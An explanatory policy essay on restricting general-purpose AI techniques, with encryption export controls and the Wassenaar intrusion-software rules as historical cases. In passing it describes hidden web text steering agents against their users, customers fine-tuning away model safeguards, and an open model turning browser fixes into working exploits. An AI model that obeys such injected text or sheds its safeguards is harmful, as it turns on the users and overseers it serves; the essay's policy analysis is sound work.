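# Capability-Agnostic Tool Restrictions: Limiting General-Purpose Techniques to Control AI Harms

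## What a tool restriction is and how to judge one

A tool restriction is a rule or technical block that limits access to a technique or product to prevent people from causing harm with it. Governments and companies have long used such restrictions, and Anderljung and Hazell (2023) list several in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*: a treaty restricts the precursors of chemical weapons, drone makers build in virtual fences that stop the aircraft at a boundary, and internet providers block or slow websites that carry pirated films. Nearly all such tools are dual-use, meaning they have both lawful and harmful uses, so a restriction usually also limits people who were doing nothing wrong.

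Many proposals for reducing harm from artificial intelligence would limit a general technique, such as automated copying from websites, regardless of which system or user is dangerous. A capability-agnostic restriction is a tool restriction that applies whatever the system can do and whatever the user intends. The phrase is a working label, not an established term in law or AI research. Anderljung and Hazell use "capability restrictions" to mean any limit on the means available to a wrongdoer, so their term includes capability-agnostic limits, although it sounds like the opposite.

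### One harm, four kinds of rule

A criminal could use an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and steal patient records. To reduce such break-ins, a government could forbid developers to publish any model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs in order to run. This restriction is capability-agnostic because it applies equally to a small model that translates Welsh and one that writes working attack code. It is also easy to administer, since an inspector only has to establish whether the developer published the weights.

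A capability-based rule depends on what a system can demonstrably do. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US executive order of June 2, 2026 directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Such a rule would not cover the Welsh translator. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) applies the idea to releasing model weights, with tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. The difficulty is measuring capability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that used training compute as a proxy for danger and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from the same year, outperformed many leading models at coding but would almost certainly not have been covered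 by the bill.

A use-based rule forbids the harmful act, whatever tool the offender used. Breaking into the hospital's network is already a crime in the United States, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. Such a law doesn't restrict honest security testers, but the police act after the theft and have to find the thief. Use-based rules can also be burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the European Union's AI Act and the American state bills modelled on it impose compliance costs on AI users, which deters adoption.

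The remaining option is a rule about who may have access. A company might check its customers' identities and turn away known scammers, while the hospital's own security staff keep full use of the model. Governments also mix the approaches. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration in 2026 banned worldwide access to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, both for fear of cyberattacks; officials lifted the restrictions at the end of June. The Mythos ban was a response to a capability, but it applied to every user. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A developer who doesn't know the threshold will find it hard to tell a capability-based rule from a capability-agnostic one.

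### The four AI techniques at issue

Web scraping is the automated copying of content from websites. Search engines, price-comparison services, web archives and academics who study online speech all depend on it. Publishers and artists want limits because AI developers collect training material this way without permission or payment, and site owners object to the cost of serving the traffic.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how lawful users adapt these models to minority languages or medical note-taking and can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Malicious users can also remove the safeguards, and developers cannot recall copies. Supporters of restricting open-weight models mainly fear that the models will help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological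 weapons. Whether to restrict them was actively disputed in 2026.

A fine-tuning API lets customers train a company's model further on their own data without holding its weights. A law firm might use one to teach a model its house style for contracts. But a customer can also submit examples that weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, while the company continues to host the model.

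AI agents, systems that take actions to complete a task, can now fill in forms, compare products and make bookings on websites, which especially helps people who find screens hard to use. People who favor restricting browsing cite large-scale fraud and spam, agents that act on a site without its owner's consent, and hidden text on a page that can make an agent act against its user.

### The argument for, and the argument against

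Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a series of steps: someone acquires the means, commits the act, the harm spreads, and society responds. Tool restrictions apply at the first step, which matters most when intervening later offers little protection. In 2021, two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug discovery program, and reversed the setting that steered it away from toxic molecules. Within a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed over 40,000 toxins, some with a predicted lethality above that of known chemical warfare agents. Arresting someone after they release such a substance would do little to protect the people exposed to it.

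Early action also spares the authorities from proving intent, which is hard to infer from a request, since a burglar and a security consultant might ask the same question about the best way into a given network. A restriction can also help even if some people get around it, because it makes misuse harder. When hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face take a model down, motivated people can still find copies elsewhere, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges the removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

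The argument against these restrictions also rests on the distance between tool and harm. A restriction imposed so early cannot take account of what a person went on to do, so it burdens lawful users too, and the people most set on harm have the strongest reason to evade it. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They would accept restrictions on means where other measures fall short, the potential harm is large, and a targeted way to intervene exists. Capability-agnostic restrictions don't distinguish between users, so they can be well targeted only where the tool has almost no lawful use, as with DeepNude, an application for removing the clothes from photographs of people. For other tools, defenders have to argue that the potential harm is large and the alternatives are weak.

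#### Ohm and the powerful user

In *The Myth of the Superuser*, the legal scholar Paul Ohm (2008) thought that legislators habitually misjudge the size of the harm. His "Superuser" is a hacker who is hard to find, immune to technical barriers and alert to every loophole. Ohm argued that such people are usually marginal, but that lawmakers write broad prohibitions to be sure of catching them, and prosecutors then use those prohibitions against ordinary people. His main example was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In a summary for the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he contended that a person might commit a felony under the Act by breaching a contract or sending a lot of email. He wanted a presumption against new laws aimed at the Superuser.

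His evidence was more suggestive than conclusive. He cited a study of lost personal records in which organisational mismanagement accounted for 60 per cent of reported incidents and hackers for 31 per cent. He also cited reports from prosecutors that identity thieves were often drug addicts with no special skill.

Opponents of tool restrictions often quote Ohm, but his argument also weakens their claim that a determined user will always find a way around. That claim is itself a story about a Superuser, and Ohm observed that both sides told such stories in the debate over copy protection. If most offenders have little skill or patience, a modest barrier could stop many of them.

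The best reply to Ohm came from the security expert Bruce Schneier (2007), who wrote in a blog post that skilled hackers put their expertise into easy software and hand it to people without the skill. One rare expert can then equip thousands of ordinary offenders, so the number of experts is a poor guide to the harm. Ohm had already conceded this on The Volokh Conspiracy, and also that a few people may cause a large portion of the damage. AI strengthens the reply because it can do some work that used to need an expert. Firefox's security fixes become public before the updated browser reaches its users. An October 2026 report on the research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned those fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

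Schneier's point that one person can package a dangerous skill for everyone does not by itself justify restriction, because one person can also strip the safeguards from a model and upload the result. After that, the rule slows only those who cannot find the upload.

#### Toner and the falling price of a capability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI may soon help terrorists or hackers cause mass harm. But she opposes the proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep such models out of circulation indefinitely. She argues that the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it. Work that needs a world-class computing cluster today often runs on a high-end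 gaming chip a couple of years later.

A policy can therefore target the frontier, where developers are few and easy to spot, or a fixed capability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack a power grid. Misuse risk depends on fixed capabilities. Toner compares controlling them to policing nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land. Enforcement would become more invasive and less effective over time.

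She proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes generally available, instead of trying to deny access indefinitely. Governments would use that time to strengthen defences by helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer and calls the existing lag between private and open models valuable.

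The strongest reply is that the buffer may be too short for defenders to do their work. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models had trailed the leading closed ones by four months on average. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six. A hospital system can hardly replace its software in that time, and in the Firefox attacks a model worked faster than even a routine update. On this view, a few more months of delay justify heavy sacrifices. But a four-month lag also means that many developers can soon match a leading model, so restricting some of them achieves little unless the others are restricted too. Toner allows that very fast progress could defeat her strategy, and she does not extend it to the risk that AI systems themselves escape human control. She and the more moderate advocates of nonproliferation disagree about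 how long a delay will hold and what defenders will do with it.

### Marginal risk

Both disputes depend on a tool's marginal risk, which is the extra harm it makes possible beyond what other available tools allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for estimating marginal risk that draws on threat modelling in computer security. The procedure was written for open-weight models, but its steps suit any tool.

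1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is, since a lone hacker and a state agency have very different resources.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without the tool.
3. Establish the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the existing risk and defences. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a virus adds little. The comparison can also be with a closed model, whose safeguards the analyst must test and not take for granted, because customers have managed to fine-tune them away.
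5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk, including by using the same technology.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had good tools for finding flaws, the researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could run the same models on their own code. The researchers found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such fakes possible, but open models fine-tuned on one person's face let non-experts make them. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, and there were few plausible defences.

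The steps give different answers as the facts change. The finding on software flaws rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. By late 2026 the Firefox result had cast doubt on that assumption, because the attack came from an openly available model and arrived before the defence had reached users.

Few studies complete all six steps. Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. They took this to mean that the six had not established an increase in risk, not that their conclusions were wrong. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the extra risk of open models over closed ones unclear.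 Ohm made a similar complaint about computer security in *The Myth of the Superuser, Part Three, The Failure of Expertise* (2007), contrasting it with the study of nuclear safety, whose researchers rigorously analyse data on risk.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not weigh a tool's benefits against its risks, covers only risks that someone has already thought of, and cannot make companies and platforms coordinate. Choosing a baseline is another difficulty. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparing a model with the world before modern AI from comparing it with the riskiest models already on the market. With the second baseline, every release can look safe while total risk climbs. If ten successive models each raise a risk by 5 per cent over the one before, the last leaves it 63 per cent higher than at the start.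 Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that some AI companies now allow themselves to relax safeguards when a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones, and warned that one company weakening its safeguards could lead many others to do the same.

### A simple model of harm averted

Marginal risk is a property of the tool. To judge a restriction one also needs to know how many people it stops and what they do next. A rough estimate is

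harm averted = H × s × c × (1 − d)

where H is the yearly number of harmful incidents, s the share of them that people commit with the tool, c the share of those that the rule stops, and d the share of the stopped incidents that happen anyway by another tool, supplier or country. That last share is displacement. It is closely related to marginal risk: where a substitute is just as good and just as easy to get, the tool adds almost nothing and d approaches 1.

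In an invented example, 1,000 incidents occur a year, 40 per cent of them are committed with the tool, and a rule stops half of those, so it blocks 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 200 incidents. If 60 per cent of the 200 are then committed by other means, the rule averts 80. With displacement of 90 per cent it averts 20, and with 10 per cent it averts 180, so the same rule's effect varies ninefold depending on displacement.

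Defenders use tools too. Suppose losing the tool keeps security staff from preventing 30 incidents, and the rule costs lawful users $5 million a year.

| Displacement (d) | Incidents averted | After subtracting 30 | Cost per incident averted, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 180 | 150 | about $33,000 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 50 | $100,000 |
| 0.9 | 20 | −10 | none: the rule adds harm |

If the loss to defenders were left out, the costs would be about $28,000, $62,500 and $250,000, and the rule in the bottom row would look merely expensive when it actually does net harm. On these figures, the break-even point is 85 per cent displacement. Whether $100,000 is a fair price depends on the incident, since it would be absurdly high for a nuisance email and very low for a death.

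Toner's argument amounts to a claim that d rises over time. Suppose d is 0.1 in the first year, 0.5 in the second and 0.9 in the third. Net of the defenders' losses, the rule prevents 150 incidents in the first year and 70 in the second, but adds 10 in the third. It therefore prevents 220 incidents at a cost of $10 million if the government repeals it after two years, and 210 at a cost of $15 million if the government keeps it for a third.

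The formula counts every incident as equal, so it handles very unlikely but very large harms badly, and these are what worry people about biological weapons. It also treats c and d as fixed numbers, though both depend on who the offenders are. Ohm's ordinary wrongdoer gives a high c and a low d, while a well-funded criminal group gives a low c and a high d. Measured values are scarce, and some of the better ones come from limits on the sale of cold medicine and painkillers.

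Five questions help in judging any restriction, even without good numbers. What harm was it meant to prevent, and how common was that harm beforehand? Whom did it stop in practice, casual offenders or committed ones? Where did the activity move, and was it easier or harder to watch there? What did lawful users lose, especially researchers who look for flaws so that someone can fix them? Could anyone undo the rule once it had stopped working? The last question tends to get the least attention. Restrictions can be hard to reverse, even though, as their advocates rightly say, a legislature can repeal a law but no one can recall a published model. According to Ohm, Congress kept widening the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. And a researcher who leaves a field because of a rule may not come back when it is repealed.

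## Export controls on encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of binary digits (bits), can read it. Governments and armies were once the main users of encryption, but by the 1990s banks, online shops and people sending email wanted it too. The United States limited the strength of encryption only for exports. No law limited the strength of the encryption that Americans could use or import, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a briefing for members of Congress.

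Until the end of 1996, US law classed nearly all encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. Courts could not review a decision to put a product on the munitions list. The State Department's William Lowell explained the purpose in a statement quoted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a federal appeals court ruling from the Ninth Circuit. He wrote that wider use of encryption would help foreign targets, such as armies, terrorists and drug smugglers, keep information from American intelligence.

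The Federal Bureau of Investigation also wanted to read the messages of criminals inside the country. Congress had not limited domestic encryption, so the Clinton administration relied on most companies' reluctance to pay for separate domestic and export versions of a product. Export controls therefore tended to limit the encryption sold to American customers as well.

### Key length as the test

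Officials judged a product mainly by the length of its key. Anyone who intercepts a message can try every possible key until one works, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. For many years the State Department generally allowed exports with keys of up to 40 bits. The US government's own Data Encryption Standard, or DES, had used 56 bits since 1977.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion guesses a second |
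|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | about 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | about 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | about 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

On average, the search finds the key halfway through, and an attacker can split the work among many machines. A thousand computers, each making a billion guesses a second, could try every 56-bit key in about 20 hours. The Congressional Research Service reports that in January 1997 a 40-bit key took 3.5 hours to break, which implies a rate of at most 87 million guesses a second.

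In the terms used for AI rules, the 40-bit limit on key length was partly capability-based, since it depended on how strong an attack a product could withstand. It took little account of users, and apart from exceptions for banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms, the same limit applied to a clinic in Lyon and a drug cartel. Key length was easy to check but was only a proxy for security, because a badly designed cipher can be weak at any key length. The limit would also become outdated, since each doubling of computer speed offsets one bit of key length, and a key that only the NSA could break would eventually be breakable by almost anyone.

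### From munition to ordinary export

The administration first tried to make strong encryption acceptable by keeping a copy of the keys. In 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting government telephone calls, with two federal agencies each holding part of every key. It hoped industry would adopt the chip too, but industry objected, above all to the government holding the keys.

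The administration next offered to let companies export stronger encryption if they built in "key recovery", a system in which a third party would keep a spare key and give it to officials with legal authority to demand it. Businesses saw some use for spare keys, since an employee who loses a key can lock a firm out of its own files. They had much less reason to want spare keys to live conversations, and they did not want the government deciding who could hold them. In September 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, asked senators to require key recovery in products sold within the United States, and the House Intelligence Committee approved a similar amendment. Vice President Gore said this was the FBI's view and not a change of policy. A year later the administration stopped insisting on key recovery for 56-bit exports.

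| Rules issued | What companies could export without key recovery |
|---|---|
| Before December 1996 | Generally 40 bits |
| December 1996 | 56 bits, if the maker undertook to develop key recovery within two years |
| December 1998 | 56 bits to almost any country; 128 bits or more to banks, health bodies and online merchants in 46 countries |
| January 2000 | Any length to non-government customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism |

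In 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the control of the Commerce Department, whose export law normally required officials to consider whether foreigners could get the same product elsewhere. His order removed that requirement for encryption. According to the order's text in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), exports could do harm even where comparable products "are or appear to be available" abroad, and the facts about foreign supply were too sensitive for public disclosure or review in court. The first claim is defensible, because a product can be on sale abroad without being widely used. But the order also meant that officials no longer had to consider whether buyers would turn to foreign products instead, and nobody outside the government could make them do so.

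#### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for the source code, the academic paper describing the method, and a set of plain-English instructions. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department gave up its claim over the paper.

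Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. She then struck down the State Department's licensing rules and, in 1997, the Commerce rules that replaced them. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her, two to one. The majority objected that officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, that no deadline applied once an application reached the President, and that the applicant could not appeal to a court.

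The ruling never took effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* recounts that the court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, and that the government loosened the rules before that hearing took place. Bernstein still argued that the new rules were too burdensome. At a 2002 hearing, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) describes how Patel relied on those promises to end the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. The government thus avoided a binding precedent, although Bernstein had won much of what he wanted in practice.

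It is hard to say how much of the loosening the lawsuit caused. The administration announced its largest change in September 1999, while the panel's ruling still stood. But the computer industry had been lobbying for years, and a House bill to relax the controls had 257 co-sponsors, a majority of members. Expert opinion had shifted as well. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) described a conflict between signals intelligence and the security needs of legitimate American businesses, and recommended relaxing the controls step by step without abolishing them. The case probably had the most effect on the rules for published source code, which were less strict in the Commerce Department's final version than in its first proposal.

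The licensing system had burdened researchers well before any court ruled on it. The Ninth Circuit cited sworn statements from people other than Bernstein. Peter Junger said that he had held back publications for fear of breaking the rules, and James Demberger had been in trouble with the State Department for posting an encryption program online. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, spent years under a criminal investigation that ended without charges. The rules also let anyone send a printed book of source code abroad but required a licence to send the same code on a floppy disk.

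### Foreign substitutes

The different treatment of code on paper and code on disk gave companies a way around the controls. Network Associates, an American firm, had bought Zimmermann's company and could not export PGP, which used 128-bit keys and had no key recovery. In March 1998 it announced that a Swiss company had written its own version from specifications in a published book. A Dutch firm sold the result under the PGP name.

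*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier survey had found by December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers found the 149 additional products in three weeks by posting a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, reading trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searching the web, where they found most of them.

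The speed suggests that the researchers missed many more. It also means that some of the growth may reflect better searching. Mexico's total rose from one product to six because the researchers came across a single company with five. A larger problem is that the list had no sales data, so a program with ten users counted the same as one with a million. The list also can't show how many foreign products would have existed if American firms had been free to compete. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the controls and had an interest in a large number, paid for part of the study, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates.

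Some other evidence in the report is more telling because it involves customers. Brokat, a German company, broke into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American firms had also lost sales of the banking software that came with it. Foreign sellers emphasized the controls in their advertising. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised customers that there were no "political" restrictions on key length.

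But these customers were banks, and nobody had been trying to keep banks from protecting their transactions. The displacement that mattered for the policy was among foreign armies, traffickers and terrorists, and there is no public evidence of which products they used, only of which ones they could have bought.

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise seventeen years later, when several governments were considering a requirement for secret access to encrypted data. It found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Germany had the most foreign products, with 112. About 44 per cent of the foreign products were free and 34 per cent were open source. Readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter supplied about 600 of the products, and the rest came from Wikipedia lists, app stores and web searches.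 The researchers called their total a lower bound.

The foreign total was lower than in 1999, which Schneier and colleagues attribute to changes in the internet, not to encryption policy. But the foreign share of products rose from 41 per cent in December 1997 (656 of 1,619) to 63 per cent in 2016. If the American limits had been keeping foreign makers in business, that share should have fallen after 2000. The methods differ too much for the comparison to prove anything, but the rise fits Schneier and colleagues' explanation that knowledge of cryptography had spread through universities, books and ready-made code. On that account, foreign supply would have grown with or without the controls.

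Schneier and colleagues also wrote that the 1999 survey had shown the controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption worldwide, but a count of products cannot show that. Their argument that a smart criminal can switch to a foreign product is sound, but it does not cover people too lazy or too ignorant to switch. They accepted that a weakened American product would still catch such people, but thought they would make other mistakes and get caught anyway, a claim an intelligence agency would dispute.

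### The case that the controls worked

The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that ran the licensing, defended the controls in annual reports to Congress. In its *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), it argued that the controls "can be very effective" because few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption and those countries mostly shared American concerns. A year later the Bureau wrote that the number of such countries was growing, but it still judged the controls effective because the growth was mainly among friendly nations and a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. The Bureau was arguing that the encryption supply had a chokepoint, a stage that most users must pass through and that someone can control.

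The United States tried to preserve its encryption controls through diplomacy. In December 1998 it persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, to end an exemption that had let them export mass-market encryption software of any key length. Members agreed to control such software above 64 bits. Nine months later, the United States announced that it was giving up most of its own limits.

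The Bureau rarely denied encryption licences. In the 1999 fiscal year it processed 1,749 applications and denied 20, and the next year it denied 9 of 1,094. The low denial rate does not show that the controls were weak, since companies seldom apply for licences they expect to be refused and may design products to fit the limit. But the Bureau published no evidence that the controls achieved their purpose, such as the number of messages that agencies could read because a target had used weak encryption. Such figures would almost certainly be secret, which leaves only the department's assessment of its own programme. The department conceded that officials had trouble detecting software sent over the internet and that open-source encryption was harder to control than proprietary products, a problem that proposals to control the export of AI models share.

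A better argument that the controls were effective is that they limited the encryption people got by default. Supporters of the controls admitted that strong encryption was on sale abroad but said that few people used it. Most people never choose an encryption product; they use whatever comes with their browser or email program, and American companies made the popular ones. Export versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers offered at most 40-bit encryption. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, cited by Hoffman and colleagues, concluded that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged its makers from improving security in general-purpose programs.

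On this view, the controls kept protection weak in much of the world's ordinary software for years. In the notation of the simple model, c was high for people who gave encryption no thought and low for those who did. The controls would have helped intelligence agencies if enough of their targets were careless, as many criminals are. They also exposed everyone else who used the same defaults, since a thief could exploit a weak key as well as the NSA could. No public estimate separates the delay caused by the controls from the slow spread of internet commerce itself. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, forecast in 1998 that keeping the policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002, but the government abandoned the policy before the forecast could be tested.

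### Export-grade encryption in 2015

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s, programmers added deliberately weak "export-grade" methods to comply with the export rules. The rules changed in 2000, but many website operators left these methods switched on so that old software would still work.

In March 2015 Karthikeyan Bhargavan, of the French research institute INRIA, and his collaborators announced a flaw called FREAK. It let an attacker who could intercept a connection force it to use export-grade encryption, break that encryption, and read or alter the data. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that still accepted export-grade encryption. On 3 March these made up 36.7 per cent of servers with certificates that browsers trusted, 26.3 per cent of all servers offering secure web connections,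 and 9.6 per cent of those at the million most popular domains. The share soon fell to 6.5 per cent among servers with trusted certificates, but only to 8.5 per cent at the popular domains over the same period.

In May, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced a related weakness, Logjam, in a different method of agreeing on keys. It affected 8.4 per cent of secure sites among the top million domains, or about 45,000 sites, and 3.4 per cent of sites with trusted certificates. It also affected 14.8 per cent of the mail servers that used one common form of encryption.

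These figures count exposed servers, not attacks. A week after the FREAK announcement, the popular sites still accepting export-grade encryption included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission. FREAK and Logjam both needed a weak option to fall back on, which existed because of the export rules, but FREAK also depended on bugs in browsers and Logjam on a flaw in the protocol. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) advised "Don't deliberately weaken cryptography", pointing out that the original key sizes were meant to be breakable only by the NSA, but that two decades of better methods and faster computers had put them within reach of many others.

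## Controls on hacking tools and their effect on security research

Security researchers need hacking tools to do their jobs, although the case for restricting these tools looks stronger than the case for restricting encryption, since encryption protects computers and messages and hacking tools get past that protection. Researchers look for flaws by attacking software, often on a machine they own, and then tell the maker. To prove a flaw is real, they usually write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a criminal who found the same flaw would write something similar.

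This overlap has been an issue for two rules. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that had tightened its encryption controls in 1998, agreed to control exports of software for breaking into computers. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works.

### Spyware and the 2013 export control

The Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. Human rights organisations sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya, as Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. In Britain, Privacy International pressed ministers to restrict sales of software that could intercept email, instant messages and webcam pictures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation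 (EFF, 2015), a digital rights group, also mentions reports of abuses in Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Turkmenistan.

At the December 2013 meeting, Britain and France persuaded the other members to add two kinds of product to the control list. The first, equipment for monitoring internet traffic across a whole network, caused little argument. The second was a group of items connected with "intrusion software". Each of the 41 member governments commits to requiring an export licence for listed products under its own law, and decides for itself which licences to grant.

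Intrusion software is software designed or modified to escape detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or alter data, or change another program's normal sequence of steps so that the other program carries out instructions from outside.

The control applies to the systems and software that generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and to the technology (know-how) for developing it, but not to intrusion software itself. The drafters had in mind commercial spyware such as the package that Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold to police and intelligence agencies for running surveillance on other people's devices. Excluding the intrusion software itself also let the victim of an attack send a sample abroad for analysis without a licence.

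### Why the definition also described research tools

The definition applies regardless of the user's purpose or whether the computer's owner has agreed. Researchers typically demonstrate a flaw in a Windows program by making the program open the Windows Calculator. This harms no one, but the program has departed from its normal steps and run instructions from outside. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, argued in a comment to the US government that the wording covered every traditional demonstration of this kind on Windows and Linux. If so, the tools for producing them would need licences.

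He also gave the example of antivirus companies, which study captured malware by running it in a sandbox, a sealed environment specially designed to communicate with intrusion software. Teachers and competition organisers hand out deliberately weak programs for students to break into. Cisco had released a tool that met every condition in the definition and broke into TeslaCrypt, a program that locks people's files for ransom, to recover the victims' keys.

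The Wassenaar lists exempted software and know-how that was already public, as well as basic scientific research. This protected free tools and conference talks, but much security work is private. Bratus and his students had studied the security of electricity-grid equipment under a confidentiality agreement, which the manufacturers required before giving them access. Some of the students were foreign, and under American rules telling a foreign national something in New Hampshire can count as exporting it. The exemption also gave researchers an incentive to publish, since they could release a working attack to the whole world without a licence but might need one to explain the same attack privately to a foreign manufacturer that could fix the flaw.

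### The American proposal and its withdrawal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, published its proposed version on 20 May 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, in the Federal Register, would require a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The Bureau expressly included products for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own network, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It would by default refuse a licence for anything with "zero-day" capabilities, meaning the ability to exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It could also demand an applicant's source code.

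EFF compared the American rule with the British implementation, which did not try to control exploits and did not restrict reporting flaws, fuzzing (feeding a program odd inputs to see if it breaks) or jailbreaking (removing a maker's restrictions from a device). Britain had adopted much the same Wassenaar text, so the difference lay mainly in how officials interpreted it and how far they kept the general exemptions. EFF was campaigning against the American rule, and the Bureau insisted that its rule did not control exploits either. But the Bureau had removed exemptions for mass-market software and named penetration testing as a target, so American companies had more reason to worry than British ones.

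The Bureau tried to reassure critics by publishing 32 answers to common questions. It said that searching for a flaw would need no licence, nor would information about the flaw's causes, but information for turning it into a reliable exploit would. Bratus replied that software makers give priority to flaws that attackers can exploit reliably despite a computer's built-in defences, so the rule would restrict the findings most important to those makers. EFF thought the line between academic and commercial work was even thinner, because the same tools produce both researchers' demonstrations and exploits for sale.

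The Bureau received more than 260 comments, which The Cipher Brief's *The Likely Impact of New Guidelines on Corporate Cybersecurity* describes as overwhelmingly critical. Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye objected, as expected of firms with products to export. Human Rights Watch also joined EFF and others in a critical submission, which is more telling because its members had good reason to want spyware controlled. Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin (2019), in *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, describe a scenario that commenters raised, in which an American finds a dangerous flaw in a foreign company's product and has to wait for a licence before warning the company. This remained hypothetical because the rule never took effect, but there was some evidence from countries that had adopted the control. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship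 of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of complying with the new rules.

In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, told industry groups that the United States would not implement the control and would ask the other members to delete it. They refused that December. A year later they agreed to three narrower changes:

- The control on software and equipment now covered items for the "command and control" of intrusion software, a phrase that fits a spyware operator's console better than it fits a sandbox.
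- The control on know-how no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them, or to cyber incident response, which means exchanging information with the people dealing with an attack.
- Software that only delivers updates authorised by a system's owner fell outside the control.

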